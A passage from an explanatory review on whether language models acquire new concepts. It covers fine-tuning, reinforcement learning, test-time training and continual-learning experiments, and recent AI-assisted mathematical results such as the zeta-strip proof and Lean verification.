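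The researchers trained ten copies of the model, each on about 5,000 documents per city for five hidden cities. The documents gave distances only to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, with small errors added, so the model couldn't just match a nearby city or a memorised figure. After training, the models named the right city 56% of the time, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. They could also use the answer when asked which food people commonly eat in the city, giving the right food an average probability of 57% against alternatives from neighbouring countries.

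In another task, the models were trained on inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, such as one that adds 14. They could often write a function's definition and, given an output, find an input that produced it. The second ability looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models already knew how to invert simple functions, so they didn't need to learn each pair in both directions.

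Putting the same documents in the prompt essentially failed for the cities, but the prompts held at most 200 documents, and the model couldn't write out any reasoning. Going from 10 documents to 200 helped little, so adding more might not have changed the result. A model that could reason in writing might do much better. The comparison shows that gradient descent can combine evidence from documents the model never sees together, but it doesn't rule out combining that evidence through prompting.

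What the models learned was also limited. They already had the concept of Paris, including its food and its country, and they learned from training that "City 50337" was another name for it. Fodor would call this belief fixation, like finding out that "dax" means "small or red". But the models could also use the connection to answer questions unlike any in the training data, so the training did more than store a label for one task.

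### What fine-tuning keeps and what it damages

Learning from a prompt and fine-tuning can leave a model in very different internal states, even when they produce equally good answers. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud". If we plot the pairs as points, a straight line separates the two labels. The model learned from up to 200 examples of each label, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning, and reached similar accuracy on new pairs either way.

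With examples in the prompt, the model made different errors than it did after fine-tuning. It favoured rules that were probably familiar from pretraining, such as labelling a pair by which number is larger. When the labels in the prompt alternated, it continued the alternation, so it gave every new pair the same label whatever the numbers were, even when the pair's correct label was in the prompt. Fine-tuning reduced the tendency to compare the two numbers.

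By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, pairs with the same label had nearly the same representation, and the representations for the two labels pointed in opposite directions. The prompted model kept much more information about the individual numbers. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that losing this information might explain why fine-tuning on a few examples often generalises poorly. A model that keeps only "Baz" or "Rud" has little information for answering a different question. But the training rewarded only the label, so the model didn't need to keep anything else, and fine-tuning on varied text might not have the same effect.

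A lasting concept also has to share the weights with everything else the model knows. Yao, Li and colleagues (January 2026) studied this in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* For 1,000 concepts, half concrete, like "dog", and half abstract, like "love", they took facts from a public database and replaced each concept's name with an invented one. They trained four models of up to 8 billion weights on these facts, and then on unrelated biographies to see what the models forgot.

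The models learned some concepts much better than others, and they tended to forget most about the concepts they had learned best. Similar concepts also interfered with each other. When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, the model gave the right answers an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 when they used the 100 least similar ones. The effect was weaker in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, where the averages were 0.81 and 0.88.

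The order of training also mattered. Models learned facts about synonyms and opposites 64% better if they had first learned which concepts were types of other concepts. This agrees with Byrnes's point that learning some ideas helps with learning others, though these facts depend on one another much less than the ideas in linear algebra do.

Yao and colleagues also identified, for each concept, the connections needed to keep at least 70% of the model's performance on it. Concepts with more densely connected parts were better learned and more easily forgotten, with correlations of about 0.45. Random sets of connections showed almost no such relation. The result is useful for predicting which concepts a later update might damage, but a correlation doesn't show that dense connections cause the forgetting.

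As with City 50337, most of the concepts were familiar ones under new names. The models had to complete statements worded differently from those in the training data, which tests a fairly small part of a concept's role in reasoning.

### Words that need training

A prompt can define a new word only if the model can already process the word's tokens. An invented word like "screeg" works because training has already set the numbers that represent each of its tokens. Models behave strangely when they are given a token whose numbers training barely adjusted, and some can't repeat it when asked.

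In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) studied how this weakness develops in versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. A reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" from its position alone. The researchers replaced the nouns and adjectives in such sentences with tokens represented by random numbers, then tested whether a classifier could identify each token's part of speech from the model's internal values. Early in pretraining it could, but by the end its accuracy had fallen to chance. As the model stored more about individual words in its weights, it lost the ability to use a completely unknown word's position to determine its part of speech.

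Researchers could preserve small models' ability to learn from a prompt by repeatedly resetting the numbers that represent each token during training. When they stopped the resets after a while, the model relied on memory for common words and on context for rare ones. How a developer trains a model therefore affects how well it can learn from a prompt.

Neologism learning adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. John Hewitt and colleagues used this in 2025 to create words for qualities such as flattery or short answers. The models could often describe a new word in plain English, and the researchers tested these descriptions by putting them in prompts in place of the word. When a description has the same effect as the word, training has added little more than a convenient name. Some descriptions worked even though they used words that seem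 unrelated to the quality, at least to human readers, so the model may group things in ways that ordinary language doesn't.

### Does reinforcement learning create skills?

In all these experiments, the training text stated or implied what the model was supposed to learn. Reinforcement learning only scores the model's attempts, so any new method has to come from the model. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so much of the debate about whether training creates abilities is now about this stage.

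One way to look for new abilities is to count the problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. This measure is called pass@k, and it is the one used for talkie's programming, with $k=100$. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a $1-0.99^{256}\approx92\%$ chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and after training it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 1% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries falls from 92% to 50%.

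Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better on one try in mathematics, programming and problems with images. With tens or hundreds of tries, the original models caught up and overtook them. With 128 tries at each problem in one mathematics set, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

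Lucky guesses could explain some of those successes, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning. They found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 primary-school mathematics problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model also gave fairly high probability to solutions written by the trained model, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the original model's abilities limit what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did let a model solve more problems.

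*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports part of this. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. But it was right on 23.5% of single tries, so these problems weren't hard for it. After training seemed to have levelled off, 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

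Whether a model already contains a solution depends on how many tries we allow, because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero and would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues accept this and use realistic numbers of tries, up to about a thousand. Suppose a solution needs five good choices in a row and the model makes each with probability 0.05. It will succeed about once in 3.2 million tries. If practice on easier problems raises each probability to 0.5, it will succeed about once in 32 tries. Training would then have made a practically impossible problem easy just by changing the probabilities of things the model could already do.

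### Skills built out of other skills

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) tested this with a small transformer whose training data the researchers controlled completely. The task was to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps like these. During reinforcement learning, the model received a point for ending with the right letter in the right format, but no guidance on which steps to take.

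The model could not solve the harder problems one step at a time within its limit of 256 tokens, so it had to find shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". With 1,024 tries at each problem, the original model solved 62.5% of the easiest group but none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. Those 32,768 failures suggest an average success rate below about one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 tries.

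The model first became better at single steps. Shortcuts, which combine steps, became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training. By the end, when the model used a shortcut, it was usually one it had found earlier in training. Researchers could easily miss this pattern in a short training run.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first than the model trained with reinforcement learning, but then stopped improving. It also tried many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. The results differed because their reinforcement learning method also used the failed attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem succeed. A valid shortcut appears in three successes and one failure, and an invalid one appears in one success and three failures. The reinforcement learning method compares the two groups, so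 it makes the valid shortcut more common and the invalid one less common, while fine-tuning on successes trains the model to copy both. If all eight attempts fail, the method has no successes to compare them with, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Each of these shortcuts combines rules the model had already learned, so in Fodor's sense none of them is a new concept. But they closely resemble Rule and Piantadosi's example of a learner who stores "lift" as a single concept and can then form thoughts that were previously too long. The stored shortcuts brought new problems within the model's 256-token limit, which expanded its practical hypothesis space.

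The team found similar results when it trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify logical circuits. The shortcuts the model learned also worked with different variables and on one pattern that the training problems had never required. A useful test would be to list those shortcuts in the original model's prompt. If it then did as well as the trained model, training would have been necessary to find the shortcuts but not to use them.

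Other work on combining skills gives mixed results. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* claims that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones, using a test in which models predict the result of operations on strings of letters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, where a player might make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 as $3\times7+5$. Their models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with new structures, but still struggled with expressions nested on the right, such as $a-(b-(c-d))$.

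Practice at combining skills seems to matter. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-weight model scored 69% on chains of three problems after training that included linked pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both, and scored near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that learning carries over better from combined tasks to single skills than the other way round.

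*Select and Improve* (2026) disputes the claim that reinforcement learning can teach composition when a model has only the separate skills. Its models learned to solve chains of three to five problems if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, probably because a model that never links two problems will rarely complete a chain of three and so has few successes to learn from. If so, the studies' conflicting results are mainly due to differences in what the models could do before reinforcement learning began.

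### How much of the gain could a prompt supply?

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how little of a trained model is needed to get most of the benefit of training. The study used Qwen3-4B and 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning had nearly doubled the model's success rate.

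The trained model almost always began its answers with "Alright". Making the original model start with the same word recovered 35% of the improvement from training, and a user could do something similar with a prompt. In another test, the original model wrote the answer but used the trained model's choice whenever the two differed on the most likely next token, which happened for only about 4% of tokens.

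| How the model produced its answers | Correct on a single try |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Original model, using the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Over 256 tries, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The mixture kept more of the original model's variety, but each try took more compute because both models had to run.

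Zhang and colleagues show that the original model can carry out most of a good solution once the trained model makes a few decisions for it, but that doesn't mean the original model already had the skill. An average chess player who could ask a grandmaster for two moves in every game would win far more often, and choosing those moves would draw on much of what the grandmaster knows. Simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" at fixed points, didn't produce the same benefit as the trained model's choices, so the trained model had learned something about when to change course.

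### Chess ideas that experts lacked

All these language models started from human text, which makes it hard to show that training gave them an idea people didn't have. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a cleaner case because it learned chess from the rules alone, by playing about 44 million games against itself. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its neural network for concepts that strong human players lacked.

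They started with positions where AlphaZero's search had compared a good line of play with a worse one. Let $z^+$ be the network's internal values for a position in the good line and $z^-$ its values for a position in the worse line. They looked for a list of numbers $v$, most of them zero, such that

$$v\cdot z^+ > v\cdot z^-$$

held at each step and across many examples. Suppose the values are $(3,1)$ in one good line and $(1,2)$ in the rejected line, and $(2,5)$ and $(1,5)$ in another such pair. Then $v=(1,0)$ works for both, since $3>1$ and $2>1$, while $v=(0,1)$ works for neither. The first number may therefore measure something that AlphaZero tries to achieve.

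A direction that separates examples might still reflect chance or a familiar idea, so the researchers applied two filters. They trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also compared the network's internal values for its own games with those for human games, and kept concepts that fitted its own games better than the human games.

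Finally, they tested four grandmasters. Each first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such puzzles, and then tried new ones. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. With so few players and no comparison group, practice could account for some of this, but four of the best players in the world probably wouldn't improve much from a little practice alone.

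The concepts had been new to these players, but people could often describe the moves in ordinary chess terms, such as giving up a piece for a lasting advantage elsewhere on the board. Boden would probably call this exploratory creativity, since AlphaZero found new possibilities within fixed rules.

AlphaZero needed millions of games to find these ideas, whereas the grandmasters learned something useful from a few examples. Discovering a concept can therefore take far more data than teaching it to an expert. Similarly, a prompt might be enough to teach a language model an idea that could only have been discovered through long training. Experiments on AlphaZero can't test this because it has no prompt, and the weaker network had to learn the concepts through changes to its weights.

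## What changes when a system keeps learning while in use?

AlphaZero had finished training before anyone searched it for concepts, and the fine-tuning experiments also trained a model before testing it. But training can also happen during use. In test-time training, software trains the model on the problem a user has just submitted, lets it answer, and then keeps or deletes the new weights. Training and use aren't separate stages in such systems, so it is more useful to ask what corrects the system and which changes remain after the task.

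### Training on one puzzle at a time

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of grids, in which one unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and asks for the result of applying that rule to a new grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a language model separately on each puzzle before it answered:

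1. They hid the output of one example pair and had the model predict it from the other pairs. Three pairs give three practice problems, and shuffling the pairs gives more.
2. They flipped, rotated and recoloured the grids to make up to 250 practice problems per puzzle.
3. They trained a small adapter on these problems by gradient descent and left the model's own weights alone.
4. The model answered the real question in several flipped and rotated versions. The software reversed the flips and rotations and took a vote.
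5. The next puzzle started with a new adapter.

The adapter was a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they hold 262,144 weights, less than 2% as many as $W$. The computer actually applies a LoRA's change, unlike the rank-one change that Dherin and colleagues derived for a prompt.

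On ARC's public evaluation set, a model with 8 billion weights went from solving 18.3% of the puzzles to solving 47.1%, partly because of the voting. A model with 1 billion weights went from 5% to 29% on a sample of 80 puzzles. The lower scores came from models that already had the example pairs in their prompts, so training on those pairs gave a further benefit. The smaller model solved 55% fewer puzzles when the practice problems left out flips, rotations and recolourings, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter.

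This is weak evidence of new concepts, because better use of familiar operations is the simpler explanation. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on artificial puzzles of the same kind, and they supplied the knowledge that a rule still holds when a puzzle is rotated. Nobody tested whether a model could use one puzzle's rule for anything else.

Other ARC systems also started afresh for each puzzle. The one in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) trained for 12 to 51 seconds per puzzle, always from the same base model. High scores no longer require training on each puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues list 82.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Their own method reached 53.0% when applied to another team's fine-tuned model, and about 62% when combined with a system that writes programs.

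In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish learning after deployment from merely computing for longer by whether the change persists. By that standard, an ARC system that changes its weights and then discards the change hasn't learned anything lasting, while a system with fixed weights and a saved file of notes may have. Sewon Min's definition requires gradient updates, so it counts the first system as learning but not the second.

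### Reading a book into the weights

An ARC puzzle comes with example answers. Ordinary text doesn't, but each word can serve as the answer to the question of what comes next. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model called TTT-E2E that goes on training in this way as it reads. After each batch of $b$ tokens, about a thousand in the main experiments, it takes one step of gradient descent on its prediction errors $\ell_t$:

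$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\in\text{batch }i}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Attention in this model reaches back only about 8,000 tokens, so the model has to store earlier information mainly in its updated weights. The updates change one feed-forward layer in each block in the last quarter of the network. A second feed-forward layer in each of those blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

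Ordinary pretraining prepares a model poorly for learning while in use, because it optimises the weights to predict well without further updates. Suppose one set of starting weights has an average error of 3.0 without updates and 2.9 with them, while another has 3.1 without and 2.7 with. Ordinary training would select the first set. Tandon and colleagues instead trained to minimise the error with updates, which would select the second.

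With 3 billion weights and 128,000 tokens of context, TTT-E2E predicted the text of books slightly better than a standard transformer that could attend to everything, and it ran 2.7 times faster. But it found a pass-key hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, against 99% for the standard transformer. Its 8,000-token attention window covers about 6% of the text, and a model with the same window and no updates scored 7%. At 64,000 tokens both models scored 13%, again about the share the window covers. The updates apparently stored nothing usable about the pass-key.

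Tandon and colleagues compare their model to someone who forgets the words of a first lecture but keeps the intuition. They have strong evidence that the model forgets, but their evidence for intuition is a lower prediction error, which could come from picking up a book's vocabulary and style. They didn't test whether the model could apply an idea from an early chapter to a new problem. The updated layers also reset between documents, so the model doesn't carry anything from one book to the next.

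### A network that writes the weight change

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a system that updates weights during use without any gradient descent at that point. A second network, called a hypernetwork, reads a document once and outputs a LoRA adapter for the language model. As *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains, the hypernetwork has learned to do in a single pass what context distillation does by training. In context distillation, a model without the document learns to answer like the same model with the document in its prompt. If $\Delta(D)$ is the change for document $D$, the aim is

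$$p_{\theta+\Delta(D)}(Q\mid\varnothing)\approx p_\theta(Q\mid D).$$

The correction happens earlier, when developers train the hypernetwork. During use, nothing checks whether the adapter is right. The change can last if an operator saves the adapter and loads it in later sessions.

However, the equation also suggests that even a perfect adapter would only make the model answer as if the document were in its prompt. The effect would persist and free up space in the context, but the model wouldn't understand the document any better. If a model can't learn linear algebra by reading a textbook, an adapter that reproduces the effect of reading it won't help.

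Doc-to-LoRA's adapters do keep details. They let a model retrieve planted facts almost perfectly from documents much longer than those used in training, while TTT-E2E failed on a similar task. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter and no document in the context, the model predicted the next token of unseen documents correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points better than without the adapter. The test supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step and covered documents of up to 4,096 tokens. It measures recitation, and the developers say they have not yet tested the adapters on real tasks.

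### Who corrects a system that trains on its own answers?

Test-time reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers or a text to predict. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a method in which a model answers the same question many times. Each answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the model keeps the changed weights for later questions.

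Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer can raise its score without adding any knowledge. Suppose a model gets one question right 60% of the time. On another, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average score on a single try is 40%. If training makes the most common answer certain, the model will always get the first question right and the second one wrong, which raises its average to 50%. But it can then no longer solve the second question, however many times it tries. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

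The measured gains are still large. In *CoRE* (2026), majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and test. *TTRL* also reports that a trained model can do better than the majority vote that supplied its rewards. This is possible because the model uses the same weights for every question, so practice on one can improve its answers to others. According to *CoRE*, training on a mistaken majority isn't wholly destructive, partly because it can still correctly withhold reward from other wrong answers. Suppose three of eight answers are "12", which is wrong, one is the correct "15", and the other four are all different and wrong. Those four correctly get no reward.

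The three wrong answers still get the reward, though, and the correct one doesn't. *TRUER* (2026) examined the rewards that one small mathematics model received and found that, late in training, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that close votes are also a problem, because another sample of answers might produce a different winner. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

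Agreement among a model's attempts is evidence of a correct answer when mistakes are scattered and correct reasoning leads to one answer. But if the model lacks a concept that the problem requires, most of its attempts may go wrong in the same way, and their agreement is no longer evidence. A good new idea would probably first appear in a few unusual attempts, and majority voting would train the model away from them. Of all the methods here, training on majority votes seems the least suited to producing new concepts.

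Other systems use outside correction. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses external tools to check answers and counts verified answers more heavily in the vote. In *vSFT* (2026), a supervisor comments on an agent's work in words, and a hypernetwork turns the comments into a weight change. Both methods depend on the tool or supervisor being right, but they can reveal when the system's usual answer is wrong.

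### Keeping notes instead

A system can also keep its weights fixed and save what it learns as text. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*. The model answers each question in its original wording and several rewordings, and the software separates the majority answers from the others. The model then compares a confident answer from each group and writes rules about what to do and what to avoid. The system retrieves the relevant rules for later questions.

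In one example, Henry and three friends share seven pizzas, each cut into eight slices, and the model must work out how many slices each person gets. The right answer is $56/4=14$, but a model that leaves Henry out divides by three and gets nearly 19. Under the resulting rules, the model must count everyone mentioned. This is useful advice about a concept the model already had. The rules also depend on majority votes, so a common mistake can become a written rule, although a person could read and delete it.

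Zheng and colleagues fairly object that test-time reinforcement learning typically goes over all the test questions several times before anyone scores its answers. Their own system has to answer each question as it arrives. Users also need answers as their questions arrive, which a method that must see all the questions in advance can't provide.

Writing good notes is difficult because the model has to separate what it has just read, which a fresh session will lack, from what its weights already supply. On long tasks, the text may also outgrow the context. The software around the model, known as a harness, then has to select what to keep, summarise or drop.

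These decisions also make test scores harder to interpret. For example, a model might score 60% on unfamiliar puzzle games with a simple harness and 95% with one that has extra features for managing context.

The model may have worked out the unfamiliar rules and then lost track of them, so the lower score wouldn't show that it can't work out such rules. The gap between the two scores wouldn't show which feature made the difference, or whether better memory was the reason. Nor would it show that the model could carry a lesson from one game to the next, or that it had formed new concepts instead of combining old ones. To find out, testers could switch the features on one at a time, and give a fresh session the notes from an earlier one. The gap would also be little evidence for or against Byrnes's claim that notes can't replace weights, because that claim concerns whole webs of new ideas.

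### Eight methods on the same model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight ways of keeping a model up to date, all on Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. It first trained the model on three unrelated tasks in turn, with 500 examples for each: using software tools, answering finance questions, and answering biology questions.

GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the model's failures, improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain had disappeared after the biology stage. This shows that a system can forget without any change to its weights, because new instructions can displace old ones. Some of the loss may be superficial, since each task required its own answer format and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. SDFT, which trains all the weights but pulls the model towards its own earlier answers, was the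 only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) gives figures for a similar sequence. After the biology stage, GEPA gained 4.6 points on biology and lost 11.8 on the earlier tasks. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that updates the weights, gained 20.6 and lost 8.3. The paper's method, which keeps a collection of separate instructions and picks the relevant ones for each question, gained 19.5 and lost 0.3. This suggests that instructions cause much less forgetting when they don't all have to fit into one prompt.

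The July study also tested models on facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and on predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise. Scores on the facts test run from 0 to 1.

| Method | What it updates | Changed facts | Share prices in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt | Best score, 0.24 at the end, but unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse |
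| SDFT | All weights, held close to the previous version | Little learned, and unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15 | Rose to about 62% |
| GRPO | All weights, using rewards | 1.6 points above the starting level on average | Got worse |
| Cartridges | A compressed cache, trained separately | No clear gain | Steady at 55–58% |
| In-place TTT | A few weights, reset after each input | No clear gain | No gain |

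Several of these results need caveats. GEPA's optimiser received rewards on validation questions about changed facts, which helps explain its lead. Many of the "changed facts" were only reformatted entries. When the researchers removed those and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT's damage to unchanged facts disappeared, but it still hadn't learned the new ones. GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the original model, and left the unchanged facts intact. SDFT's share-price result is also uncertain, because by the end of the sequence only one later year was left to test. That year had about 50 reports, and with so few, chance alone typically moves a score by seven points.

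The most realistic test used chains of tasks in a browser version of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. A program checked the result of each step. Giving a 32-billion-parameter model a file of lessons from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model completed none of these chains at first, but completed 40% after the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger model's successful attempts. The fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

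Whether a system should learn by keeping notes or by updating its weights therefore depends on what has changed and how reliable the feedback is. These tests involve new facts, formats and procedures, and none shows a system creating a new concept. The strong results on Gmail also relied on a program or a better model to identify which attempts succeeded.

### What current products do

The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude save text about a user and add it to the context of later conversations. Coding agents similarly read files of project notes at the start of a session and summarise their work when the context fills up. As of October 2026, no major developer has announced a general chatbot that changes its weights during a conversation.

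One obstacle is cost, since serving many people from a single copy of the weights saves money, and personal adapters complicate that. Another is safety. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns that someone could feed false information to a model that updates quickly, and a system that changes after sale is also harder to regulate.

The code editor Cursor has come closer than the chatbots to learning while in use. In September 2025, its developers said they were using data on whether users accepted suggested edits to retrain the model that makes them, and releasing new versions several times a day. Those updates go to everyone who uses the editor, so a programmer who rejects a suggestion in the morning may be working with a slightly different model by the afternoon, trained mostly on other people's choices.

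## Do recent AI discoveries show new concepts?

A scientific discovery looks like stronger evidence of a new concept than an editing model getting better at a familiar job after retraining on programmers' choices, because nobody had made the discovery before. But some announced discoveries had already been made. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant that he didn't know of a solution.

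AI systems have since solved problems that really were open. The most famous is the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved in November 2026 working with Claude. Solving an open problem doesn't by itself show that a system formed a new concept, so it helps to ask four questions about each case.

1. Did the system introduce a notion or combine known ones? As with the matrix, a practical test is whether the notion opens up questions that were out of reach before.
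2. Did this happen with fixed weights, or did the system train on the problem? AlphaZero, for example, found its chess ideas over millions of training games, so they are no evidence about what a model can do in use.
3. What did people, search and checkers contribute? A person may have supplied the main idea, and an automatic checker can pick out one correct attempt among thousands of bad ones.
4. Has anyone reused the notion? An idea that works on other problems is more than a step in one proof.

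### A strip without zeros

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so it claimed to have fully solved about 6% of them.

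One of the most discussed results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann Hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out only a thin region along each edge of the strip, and that region gets thinner higher up. The new proof shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none of these zeros has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip.

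The number of primes below $x$ therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. For $x=10^{24}$ this bound is about $10^{21}$, whereas the Riemann Hypothesis would give roughly $10^{12}$. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called the result "very strong" and said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis.

The proof contains a new sieve, a method for counting the numbers left after removing those with certain divisors, but sieves are an old family of tools. According to the manuscript, the main contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues sum up the proof's originality as "nothing much", with a question mark. On this evidence, the proof mostly combines known ideas, although the combination gives a result that experts had thought out of reach.

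The second question is harder to answer. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the weights probably stayed fixed while the model worked on each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model. The zeta result was an exception in any case. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that it didn't come from the usual procedure, which averaged about three hours of computing per result, and that people edited the write-up for readability. So there is little public information about how the model found the result or how much help it had.

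Other work has already used the result, including four more papers in the same release. However, an author can cite the absence of zeros above 7/8 without using, or even understanding, the new sieve. Mathematicians can likewise use another October result, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, without understanding its proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that this result had simplified his work by removing some technical difficulties, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof (*FT*, 2026, as relayed by 72news.ru). Mathematicians would need to understand the proof before they could reuse its ideas.

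OpenAI's earlier disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, in May 2026, is a better example of a reusable idea. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and people substantially improved the result within weeks. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week after publication, human researchers adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture. The model had found a new connection between existing mathematical ideas.

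### What a computer check establishes

Many of these proofs exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check shows that a theorem follows from the axioms. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one, and the check doesn't show whether the ideas are new.

Formal verification doesn't guarantee that people are reading the proof the computer checked. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion, with both a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Anyone looking for a new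 concept in the paper may therefore be studying ideas that the verified proof doesn't use.

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the logic. Alpöge's proof makes the October zeta result much less important as mathematics, since the full hypothesis implies it, but it doesn't change how original the October proof was.

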